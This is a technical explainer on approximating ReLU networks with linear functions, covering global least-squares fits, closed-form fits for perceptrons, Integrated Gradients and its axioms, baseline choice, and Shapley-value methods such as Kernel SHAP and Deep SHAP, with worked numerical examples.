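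The simplest case is a single ReLU unit whose input x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The unit's slope is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the best linear fit has slope 0.5. Its intercept is the unit's average output, 1/√(2π) = 0.399, because x averages zero. The output has variance 0.341, and the linear fit accounts for 0.5² = 0.25 of it, so R² is 0.25/0.341, or about 0.73.

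The coefficients agree, but the intercepts do not. Both regional rules of the ReLU unit, x and 0, have an intercept of zero, so averaging them gives 0.5·x instead of 0.5·x + 0.399. The average rule is too low by |x|/2, and its R² is only 0.27. Anyone who averages front-propagation results should therefore recalculate the intercept from the average output.

A worse case is the absolute value |x|, which a network can compute with two hidden units as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones. With the same distribution of inputs, the slopes cancel, so the best linear function is the constant 0.798 and R² is 0. A zero coefficient therefore does not mean that the input is irrelevant, since here the input alone determines the output.

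*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a function of two independent inputs that contains a multiple of x1² and a multiple of x2. If x1 is distributed symmetrically around zero, its global coefficient is zero however large the multiple of x1² is, but an importance measure based on Shapley values can still rank x1 above x2. A coefficient near zero can therefore mean either that an input has little effect or that its effects in different regions cancel.

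### The choice of data changes the function

If every input in the dataset lies in one region and the inputs vary enough to determine all the coefficients, least squares returns that region's rule, with an R² of 1. In the running example, three points that do not lie on a line are enough. At (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 2), the network outputs 3, 4 and 7, and the fit is x1 + 3·x2 − 2.

| Inputs for the running example | Global linear function | R² |
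|---|---|---|
| The four points (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) | 0.75·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Both hidden units active | x1 + 3·x2 − 2 | 1 |
| Only h1 active | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 | 1 |
| Only h2 active | −x1 + x2 | 1 |
| Independent normal inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 | −0.02·x1 + 0.98·x2 − 0.16 | 0.58 |

All five functions describe the same network, but the coefficient of x1 ranges from −1 to 2, and three different functions have a perfect R² of 1. That score shows only that the network is linear on the inputs in the dataset, not how it behaves elsewhere.

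A "global" linear function therefore covers only one distribution of inputs, and anyone who reports it should say which one. A bank that fits the function to this year's applicants may get different coefficients next year, even with the same network, because the new applicants fall in different regions.

### A closed form for perceptrons

Least squares normally requires running the network on a sample of inputs. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, show how to calculate the fit from the weights alone. Their method covers multilayer perceptrons (networks of dense layers) with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, as well as gated linear units, a related type of layer common in transformers.

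The method is easiest to follow for ReLU units. Each unit's weighted sum is a linear function of normal inputs, so it also has a normal distribution, whose mean m and standard deviation s follow from the weights, the bias and the distribution of the inputs. The probability that the unit is active is Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. By Stein's lemma, the global coefficients are

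β = W2 · P · W1

where P has the units' probabilities of being active on its diagonal. This is the formula for a regional rule, with each 0 or 1 in the mask replaced by a probability. The unit's average output, needed for the intercept, is m·Φ(m/s) + s·p(m/s), where p is the standard normal density. Setting m to 0 and s to 1 gives the 0.399 of the single ReLU unit.

These formulas give the last row of the table above. With standard normal inputs, the first hidden unit of the running example is active with probability 0.24 and the second with probability 0.5. The coefficient of x1 is 2·0.24 − 0.5 = −0.02, which is close to zero because the two units' effects almost cancel. The coefficient of x2 is 2·0.24 + 0.5 = 0.98.

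The paper prints Stein's lemma as a formula for the average product of an input and a hidden unit's output, which is correct only if the input has mean zero. For other inputs, the formula gives the covariance of the input and the output, so anyone implementing the method should check this step.

In a deeper network, the formula fails after the first hidden layer because the outputs of ReLU units are not normally distributed. The average gradient still gives the right coefficients if the network's inputs are normally distributed, but one has to estimate it by averaging over a sample.

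#### Linear and quadratic fits to a digit classifier

Belrose and Rigg applied the method to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST. Images of ten digits do not follow a single normal distribution, so they gave each digit its own, with the mean and covariance of that digit's real images. The least-squares formula still applies to this mixture, but the coefficients may no longer equal the average gradient. They cite earlier work which found that people have difficulty telling such a mixture's samples from real digits.

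Belrose and Rigg also fitted quadratic functions, which add a term for the square of each input and the product of each pair. These can represent a curved effect such as x1², or an interaction in which the effect of one pixel depends on another. The calculation is still linear least squares, with the squares and products treated as extra inputs. But 784 pixels have 307,720 squares and products, and their covariance table would have about 95 billion entries, too many to fit in a graphics processor's memory. So they started with the solution for standard normal inputs, for which the table is very simple, and improved it using random samples from the mixture.

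At the end of training, the quadratic functions explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. The linear functions had a lower R², but it stayed above roughly 0.8 during a run of about 10,000 training steps. These scores are for the artificial digits and could be lower for real images.

The linear fit improved for the first few hundred training steps, then got worse. The share of variance it missed began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the share missed by the quadratic fit hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a phase in which the network learns to use relationships between pairs of pixels. The early improvement is less certain, because it disappears when they compare predicted probabilities instead of the variance in the outputs.

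They also tested whether the network depends on what the linear coefficients identify. The coefficients for the ten digits define ten directions in the 784-dimensional space of images. Removing the four strongest directions from every test image reduced the network's accuracy to below 50 per cent, and removing all ten reduced it to nearly the level of guessing, although people could still read the digits. This is stronger evidence than R² alone, because it comes from changing the network's inputs and observing the effect. It would be useful to know whether removing the directions found by an ordinary linear classifier, trained on the digits without reference to the network, lowers the network's accuracy as much.

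The approach has two main limits. First, the real inputs may be far from any mixture of normal distributions, in which case Belrose and Rigg suggest starting from their solution and adjusting it on real samples. Second, the number of terms grows so quickly that they consider quadratic functions the most complex feasible for large networks. If the best quadratic function fits poorly, their approach cannot do much more.

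### Nearly linear early in training

Earlier research on how networks learn also suggests that they start out close to linear. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting the weights in small steps, and examined how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain at each step.

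Their measure uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They first calculate how much the network's predictions reduce uncertainty about the correct labels, and then how much they still reduce it once the linear classifier's predictions are known. The difference is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains, so if the second amount is zero, the linear classifier explains all of that performance.

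Each task had two classes. One task was to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, two used CIFAR-10 photographs, and one used artificial data. Nakkiran and colleagues took measurements at the step where the network first did as well as the linear classifier. For comparison, they used an equally accurate random classifier whose errors did not depend on the input.

| Task | Explained by the linear classifier | Explained by the random classifier |
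|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Photographs, animals or objects | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Photographs, first or last five classes | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Artificial data | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The linear classifier explains far more than the random one, so the early network has learned something specifically linear. Nakkiran and colleagues write that the linear classifier accounts for "almost all" of the early improvement, which somewhat overstates the 74 to 80 per cent it explains. Later in training, the part explained by the linear classifier stays roughly constant while the network goes on improving, so the network keeps what it learned first and adds nonlinear patterns to it.

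These results are about predicted classes and do not show that the network is a linear function at any stage, as Nakkiran and colleagues point out. In one of their examples, the border between the two classes is very crooked away from the training data, but a linear classifier still agrees with most of the network's predictions because few inputs fall in that region.

Later work supports the general pattern. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes networks as moving from simple linear functions to more complex ones during training. It relates this change to the data: networks come to use increasingly complicated statistics of their inputs, beyond averages and pairwise correlations. The rise in the linear fit's error in Belrose and Rigg's experiment is consistent with this account.

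The early linear phase is of limited help for explanation because people normally use networks after training has finished. On the task of distinguishing the first five classes of photographs from the last five, the best linear classifier is right about 58 per cent of the time, while an 18-layer network that Nakkiran and colleagues trained is right more than 90 per cent of the time. Any linear classifier must therefore disagree with that network on at least 32 per cent of the images, or it would be right more often than the best one. In general, the more a classifier outperforms the best linear model, the less closely a linear model can reproduce its decisions.

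### Measured fidelity on real tasks

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured the R² of global linear functions for three small ReLU networks that predict numbers. The first network learned the curve x·sin(x) between −4 and 4, and its global linear function had an R² of −0.01. This curve is symmetric around zero, so its slopes cancel as those of |x| do. (R² can fall slightly below zero when the inputs used to test the function differ from those used to fit it.)

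The second network predicted medical insurance costs from real records, and its global linear function matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92. But against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear regression fitted directly to the costs had 0.78, and the global linear function had only 0.67. Eshbaugh concludes that a function can be faithful to a network and still miss what makes the network better than a simpler model.

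The conclusion is correct, but the R² gap of 0.11 between the two linear models is suspiciously large. If both were fitted by exact least squares to the same data, adding a linear function of the inputs to the network's predictions could raise the network's R² by the same 0.11, from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for insurance costs. The gap may come from differences between the training and test records, or in how the functions were fitted.

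For the third network, which predicted California house prices, Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of the data by income, leaving out the lowest and highest tenths. R² was about 0.65 for the middle group and the highest tenth, but 0.29 for the lowest. A score for the middle group alone would not reveal the poor fit for the lowest incomes.

Eshbaugh attributes the low score to highly nonlinear behaviour among the low-income records. However, the description suggests that the linear function came from the middle group. If so, the network could be perfectly linear for low incomes and still score low because its coefficients are different there, as they are in the separate regions of the running example. Refitting the function to the low-income records and recomputing R² would show whether a different linear function describes the network well there or whether none does.

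### How much the fit varies between samples

Exact least squares has no random step, so the same network and dataset always give the same global linear function. A different sample of inputs can give a different function, but only if the network is nonlinear over those inputs. Within a single region, every sample that uniquely determines the coefficients gives the same rule.

The variation shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size. For the ReLU unit with standard normal inputs, the best slope is 0.5. With samples of 100 inputs, about 95 per cent of the fitted slopes would lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and with samples of 10,000, between 0.49 and 0.51. Generating more outputs from a network usually takes little compute, so the main constraint is the number of realistic inputs available. The coefficients also vary more when some inputs are almost copies of others.

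The textbook formula for the uncertainty of a regression coefficient assumes that errors are equally large at all inputs. It can be badly wrong for a linear fit to a network, because the errors vary systematically with the input. For the ReLU unit, they are largest far from zero, where they also have the most influence on the slope. With 100 inputs, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 0.03, but the correct value is about 0.05. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using robust standard errors, which allow the size of the errors to vary.

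They also measure repeatability directly with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data with replacement and refits the function to each one. For each new set of coefficients β′, they calculate

D = (length of β′ − β) / (length of β)

and average 1/(1 + D) over the samples, so that a score of 1 means that the coefficients never change. If the original coefficients are (3, 4) and a new sample gives (3, 4.5), D is 0.5/5 = 0.1 and the score is 0.91.

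Because D is relative to the size of the coefficients, it becomes very large when they are close to zero. For |x| with standard normal inputs, samples of 100 give small slopes that are as often negative as positive, so the score is poor. The poor score is useful because readers can tell from it not to interpret the sign of the slope.

The bootstrap covers only part of the uncertainty. Kim and colleagues choose the inputs with the highest Shapley-based importance and then fit a linear function to those alone. They note that their confidence intervals do not account for this selection. Another sample could lead to a different selection. The bootstrap also keeps the network fixed and draws every sample from the same data, so a good score does not show whether the result would hold for a retrained network or a different population.

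A repeatable function can also fit poorly, so Kim and colleagues report R² alongside the stability score. For the ReLU unit, for example, almost all samples of a million inputs give a slope within 0.001 of 0.5, but R² is still about 0.73.

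## Integrated Gradients as an average of linear rules

For normally distributed inputs, the best global coefficients are the network's average slopes over the distribution. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, also averages slopes, but only along the straight line from a baseline to a single input. In a ReLU network, that line passes through several regions, so each feature's attribution is an average of its regional coefficients multiplied by its change from the baseline.

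For an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to feature i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ s_i(x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

Here s_i is the gradient's entry for feature i, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line. Programs usually estimate it by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points and averaging the results.

### Flat gradients

Gradient times input is a quicker way to get attributions, and Viaña and Barua and colleagues use it to calculate their contributions. It can miss a feature completely if the function is flat at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input assigns x an attribution of 0. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients averages the slope along the line from 0 to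 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2·0.5 = 1.

In Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, the method's inventors describe an image classifier that correctly labelled a photograph "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. Gradient times input, summed over all the pixels, came to only 0.000046. When they scaled the photograph's brightness from zero to its normal level, the probability hardly changed above 20 per cent of normal brightness. It rose mainly among the very dark versions, where the gradients were largest for the pixels of the boat and its jets of water.

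The inventors call the tiny sum a first-order Taylor approximation of the prediction, but the sum omits the constant term. The full local linear function correctly predicts that making pixels slightly brighter or darker would make almost no difference.

Softmax also exaggerates the problem, because the slope of a probability p contains the factor p·(1 − p), which is 0.000039 here. For the log-odds of the prediction instead of its probability, gradient times input would have been about 1.2. This is still well below the log-odds of 10.2, but the gap is proportionally much smaller.

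### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues found that experiments could not separate the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the network it explains, so they began with axioms. Integrated Gradients satisfies implementation invariance and completeness, as well as these four:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution.
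- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets an attribution of zero.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Completeness holds because, at each point on the line from the baseline to the input, multiplying each feature's slope by its total change and adding up the results gives the rate at which the output changes. Integrating this rate along the line gives the total change in output. Completeness implies sensitivity because, if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must receive the whole difference in output.

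Integrated Gradients has helped people find faults in networks. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they need, it showed that the word "charles" triggered the yes/no label. In a chemistry network, atoms bonded to different neighbours received identical attributions, which led Sundararajan and colleagues to a flaw in the network's design.

### What makes it the only answer

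Integrated Gradients comes from economics, where the Aumann–Shapley method divides the cost of a joint project among its participants. Sundararajan and colleagues used a theorem from that field to argue that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. A path method adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. They also argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

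Later work found counterexamples and other problems in both steps, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. For instance, a path that is straight when the features have equal values and equal baselines, but curved otherwise, still preserves symmetry because the axiom applies only in the first case.

The paper, which appeared in a journal in 2025, puts the claim of uniqueness on a firmer footing. Linearity, completeness and dummy are not enough, even with a fourth axiom, non-decreasing positivity. This axiom forbids negative attributions if moving the features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. Together, the four axioms allow any average over monotone paths, on which no feature ever moves back towards its baseline. Shapley values are one such average. Each of the four characterizations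 therefore needs more specific assumptions:

| Assumptions | What the distinctive assumption requires |
|---|---|
| A single monotone path, symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Converting a feature's units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the input values |
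| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | If one feature's slope never exceeds another's between baseline and input, its attribution per unit of change doesn't either |
| A rule for products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximations | Features share the credit for a product in proportion to their exponents |

The last rule matters for a function such as x1¹⁰⁰·x2. If both inputs rise from 0 to 2, Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the credit to x1, while Shapley values divide it equally. This characterization covers only smooth functions, but the other three characterizations also cover ReLU networks, wherever Integrated Gradients is defined.

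Someone who thinks in terms of coefficients will probably find symmetric monotonicity the easiest assumption to accept, because it only requires attributions to respect the order of the slopes. The rule for products comes close to assuming the result. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems at first more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining a model. They also doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

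### From regional rules to attributions

Inside a region, the gradient consists of the regional rule's coefficients, so the integral becomes a sum over the regions that the line crosses:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · (p1·a1,i + p2·a2,i + …)

Here p1 is the fraction of the line in the first region, a1,i is that region's coefficient for feature i, and so on for the other regions.

In the running example, the first third of the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) lies in a region with coefficients (−1, 1), and the rest lies in one with coefficients (1, 3). The average coefficient of x1 is −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3, and x1 changes by 2, so its attribution is 2/3. The average coefficient of x2 is 1/3 + 2 = 7/3, and x2 changes by 1, so its attribution is 7/3. The attributions add up to 3, the change in the output. Gradient times input, which uses only the last region's coefficients, gives 2 and 3.

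The averages 1/3 and 7/3 are not the coefficients of any regional rule, so they don't reliably predict the effect of changing an input. Raising x1 slightly from (2, 1) increases the output by 1 per unit, not 1/3. The attribution to x1 also doesn't predict the effect of removing x1. The attribution is 2/3, but setting x1 to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0.

The formula fails if part of the line runs along a border between regions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example max(x1, x2) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Since x1 and x2 are equal all along the line, the slopes and attributions are undefined. Software may still return an answer. If it treats the slope of ReLU at zero as 0, the entire attribution goes to x2 when the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and to x1 when the network computes it as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1. Implementation invariance therefore fails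 in such cases, though they are rare with real data.

### Agreement on linear models

In a linear model, the slopes are the same everywhere, so Integrated Gradients returns each coefficient times the feature's change from the baseline. Baseline Shapley values give the same result. Each one is a feature's average effect when the features are switched one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values, taken over all possible orders, and in a linear model that effect is the same in every order.

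The same result follows from the dummy, completeness and linearity axioms. For a single term w1·x1, every other feature gets zero by dummy, so x1 gets the entire change, w1·(x1 − x′1), by completeness. By linearity, the attributions for a sum of such terms add up, and the constant contributes nothing. All methods that satisfy these three axioms therefore give the same attributions on a linear model, so testing them on one cannot show which is better.

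Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even if the network is linear all the way from the baseline to the input. In the running example, the baseline (3, 2) and the input (5, 4) lie in the region with the rule x1 + 3·x2 − 2. Regions are convex, so this one contains the whole line between the two points, and Integrated Gradients gives 2 and 6. But Shapley values also use the network's outputs at the mixed inputs (5, 2) and (3, 4). Because (3, 4) lies in another region, the Shapley values are 2.5 and 5.5.

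### How accurate the usual approximation is

Sundararajan and colleagues report that between 20 and 300 gradients are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise checking that the attributions add up to about the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, and using more gradients if they do not.

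In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this advice with ExactLine, which finds the segments of a line on which a network is linear. It works through the network one layer at a time. In the first hidden layer, each weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the line, so its values at the two ends determine where it crosses zero. In the running example, the first unit's sum goes from −1 to 2 and crosses zero a third of the way along. The second unit's sum goes from 0 to 1, so it is positive after the starting point. The crossings divide the line into segments. Within each segment, the first layer's outputs also change at a constant rate, so ExactLine can find the second layer's crossings in the same way, and so on. One gradient from the middle of each final segment is enough to compute Integrated Gradients exactly.

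The number of segments could in theory grow exponentially with the number of layers. In practice, most units do not switch on or off along a given line, and ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used three classifiers of small photographs, with a black image as the baseline. They compared the exact attributions with approximate ones, using enough gradients for the approximate attributions to add up to approximately the right total. They also measured how many gradients it took to get within 5 per cent of the exact attributions. The left sum, which was the standard method at the time, uses the gradient at the start of each step, and the trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at both ends.

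| Network | Average error when the total was about right | Gradients for the exact answer | Left sum, to within 5% | Trapezoidal rule, to within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

The last two columns leave out images that needed more than 1,000 gradients, so they somewhat understate the number required. The trapezoidal rule needed fewer gradients on average, but for every network it was less accurate than the left sum on some images. The exact calculation took between 19 and 52 times as many gradients as a left sum accurate to within 5 per cent. ExactLine is therefore most useful for choosing, on a test set, how many gradients to use, as Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest.

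The total can be right while the attributions are wrong because errors in different features cancel. Consider

f = ReLU(5·x1 − 4·x2 − 0.5) + 5·x2

with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The hidden unit switches on halfway along the line, so the exact attributions are 2.5 for x1 and 3 for x2. With gradients at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the hidden unit is active at three of the five points, and the estimates are 3 and 2.6. The total is 5.6 instead of 5.5, an error of less than 2 per cent, but the two features have swapped places in the ranking.

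Sotoudeh and Thakur also used ExactLine to measure how quickly a local linear function stops describing the network as the input changes. Along the line from a photograph to a slightly altered copy that the network misclassified, the gradients differed from the gradient at the photograph by more than 250 per cent on average. Networks trained with DiffAI, a method for resisting such alterations, typically had less than a third as many linear segments on photographs.

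#### Work since ExactLine

Later research has confirmed that checking the total is a weak test. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) points out that the error in the total is only a lower bound on the true error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the error in the total equals the error in the numerical integral, and uses this to justify the total error as a measure of accuracy. But the proof adds up the features first, so large errors in individual features could still cancel. The paper avoids approximating the integral by building networks for graph data, such as molecules, out of polynomials. The slopes along the line are then also polynomials, which a program can integrate exactly.

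ExactLine doesn't work for transformers, because they have no linear segments. A practical alternative is to increase the number of gradients until the individual attributions stop changing. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses this test for a related method that divides the change in output among the paths through a network. With only 8 steps, the error in the total was below 1 per cent. For the vast majority of images, the highest-ranked paths at 64 steps overlapped by more than 90 per cent with those at 512 steps. Anyone who reports a ranking of features could easily run the same test.

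### Choosing the baseline

Averaging more gradients can remove the numerical error, but it doesn't help choose the baseline. The formula gives zero attribution to any feature at its baseline value. If the baseline is a black image, black pixels get no credit, even in a photograph of a black beetle.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to nearly the whole output. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope can be altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but explanations that use it as the baseline could contain traces of the microscope. They suggest a black image for photographs, although random noise also qualifies, and an embedding of all zeros for text, although no real text has such an embedding.

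The running example shows how much the choice can matter. The network outputs 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), so all three are neutral baselines for the input (2, 1):

| Baseline | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2/3 | 7/3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Average of the three | 11/9 | 16/9 |

Every row adds up to 3, so completeness is no reason to prefer one over another. Averaging over several neutral inputs makes the result less dependent on any single one, but it still depends on which ones are included and how often. Adding more neutral inputs like (0, 1) would raise the share of x1.

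Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, also argue against relying on a single baseline. One of their examples is x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. They say that choosing any one of these as the baseline might introduce bias. But this function has only one input, so that input receives the whole change in output whichever of the three is the baseline. The problem arises only with two or more inputs, as in the table.

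Their solution is to build many baselines by copying random patches of the input image into a default image, then average the attributions. This brings the results closer to Shapley values, which they treat as the more accurate standard. The averaged attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output for the patched images, not its output for the default image, so users need to know how the patches were chosen. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (2026) connects the two methods differently, with a step size that gives baseline Shapley values when set to 1 and Integrated Gradients when set to the number of features.

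Using more baselines takes more computation. For one calculation with a language model, *XU-RS* (2026) used 128 baselines. It computed 512 gradients for each of 123 baselines and 2,048 for each of the other five, for a total of 73,216.

It is also hard to tell which baseline is best. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examined fixed baselines and baselines drawn from a distribution, and concluded that they remain hard to compare quantitatively. A common test replaces the highest-ranked pixels and measures how far the output falls, but choosing the replacement values amounts to choosing another baseline. Anh (2025) writes that no single baseline works for all inputs and that AI has no truly neutral one.

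A baseline is easier to choose when the explanation has to answer a particular question. If a bank customer wants to know why her risk score is higher than average, a typical customer is a sensible baseline. If she wants to know why it has risen since last year, the baseline should be her record from that time. The two sets of attributions may differ considerably, and both can be correct.

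## Shapley-value attributions and their averages over a dataset

Integrated Gradients moves all the features from the baseline to the input together, while Shapley values come from switching them one at a time, in every possible order. Computing Shapley values requires only the model's outputs, so the method also works for models without useful gradients, such as decision trees. But the number of outputs required doubles with each added feature.

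### The formula

In cooperative game theory, the Shapley value divides the cost of a shared service among the players who use it. To apply it to a network, one treats the features as players and chooses a number v(S) for every set S of features, which stands for the network's output when only those features are present. The attribution to feature i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

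The sum covers every set S that does not contain i. |S| is the number of features in S, and n is the total number of features. The factor in square brackets is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. With three features, this probability is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

In the running example, the input is (2, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The network outputs 3 with both features present and 0 at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), where at least one is missing. Whichever feature is added first therefore contributes 0, and the second contributes 3. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1.5, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 and 7/3.

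### What it means to remove a feature

A network needs a value for every input, so one has to decide what it receives when a feature is absent. There are three common choices:

- Baseline Shapley values replace the absent features with their baseline values.
- Marginal Shapley values replace them with values from randomly chosen records and average the outputs, ignoring any relationship between the absent features and the present ones.
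- Conditional Shapley values average the outputs only over records that agree with the input on the features that are present.

Suppose a dataset contains only the records (0, 0) and (2, 1), equally often, and a model outputs x2 and ignores x1. For the input (2, 1), the marginal method gives 0 to x1 and 0.5 to x2. The conditional method gives 0.25 to each, because knowing that x1 is 2 reveals that x2 is 1.

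Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. Only three of its ten features had nonzero coefficients, but conditional values computed from the training data were nonzero for the other seven as well. They also showed that if no other record shares any of the input's feature values, as often happens with continuous measurements, every feature gets the same conditional attribution, whatever the model computes. Averaging over similar records avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar the records have to be.

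The marginal method has a different weakness. It runs the network on combinations of values that may never occur, such as (2, 0) and (0, 1) in the two-record dataset, and training has done little to control the outputs on those combinations. It is still the better choice for describing the function that a network computes, because it always gives zero to a feature that the network ignores.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional method, but simplify the calculation by assuming the features are independent. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, note that popular algorithms, including Kernel SHAP, typically compute marginal values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods agree when the features are independent but generally differ otherwise. Researchers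 often justify Shapley values by a theorem that only one attribution method satisfies certain axioms, but the theorem applies only after someone has chosen v(S). Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the range of choices makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) prove in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that marginal values are also averages of baseline Shapley values, with each record in a background dataset used as the baseline in turn. If the background for the running example is (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), the baseline values for the input (2, 1) are (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3), (3, 0) and (0, 0). The average is 1.125 for each feature. The two averages add up to 2.25, which is the output of 3 minus the background's average output of 0.75.

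The choice of background can change which features matter most in an explanation. Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction that a 67-year-old man had a high risk of dying within 15 years. When the background was the general population, his age and sex were the main reasons for the prediction. When it was other men over 60, his age and sex hardly mattered, and his predicted risk was not a particular cause for concern.

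### Kernel SHAP: a linear function of presence

Kernel SHAP computes Shapley values by linear regression. Lundberg and Lee write the explanation of one prediction as

g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φn·zn

where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The regression chooses the coefficients that bring g(z) closest to v(S) over all sets of features, and gives a set of k features the weight

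(n − 1) / (C(n, k) · k · (n − k))

where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, the best coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes the result as an additive approximation that summarises each player's average contribution to the game.

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so g must match v exactly at both. With ten features, a set of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a set of five gets 0.0014. LIME's weights are heuristic, and its regression does not generally return Shapley values.

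In the running example with the baseline (0, 0), φ0 must be 0 and the two coefficients must add up to 3. The two single-feature sets have equal weights, and the network outputs 0 for both, so the best fit is g = 1.5·z1 + 1.5·z2. This function matches the network when both features are present or both are absent, but it predicts 1.5 instead of 0 when only one is present.

A Shapley explanation is therefore a linear function of variables that indicate whether each feature is present. The coefficient of 1.5 for x1 describes a switch from 0 to 2, so it does not give the effect of a small change in x1, and neither does an Integrated Gradients attribution.

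The global linear function in an earlier section, 0.75·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.75, was fitted with equal weights to the same four points. Switching x1 from 0 to 2 or x2 from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 to its output, just as in the Shapley explanation. Only the constant differs, because ordinary least squares does not have to match any point exactly. With more than two features, the different weights generally change the coefficients too.

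When there are many features, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the possible sets of features. The package described in *shapr* (2025) draws sets with probabilities proportional to their weights. It always includes the empty and full sets, whose infinite weights it replaces with a large number such as a million.

### Deep SHAP: passing Shapley values backwards

Deep SHAP uses the network's structure to avoid running it on thousands of mixtures. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity on the input with its activity on the baseline and passes credit backwards, layer by layer.

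The simplest version, the Rescale rule, divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its weighted sum. This gives the slope of the line through two points of the activation function, whereas front-propagation uses the tangent at one point. The Rescale rule then multiplies these slopes by the weights, as in an ordinary backward pass, and multiplies the result by each feature's change from the baseline.

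In the running example, the first unit's sum rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its slope is 2/3. The second unit's sum and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1. The coefficient of x1 is 2·(2/3) − 1 = 1/3, and that of x2 is 2·(2/3) + 1 = 7/3. Multiplying these coefficients by the input changes of 2 and 1 gives attributions of 2/3 for x1 and 7/3 for x2.

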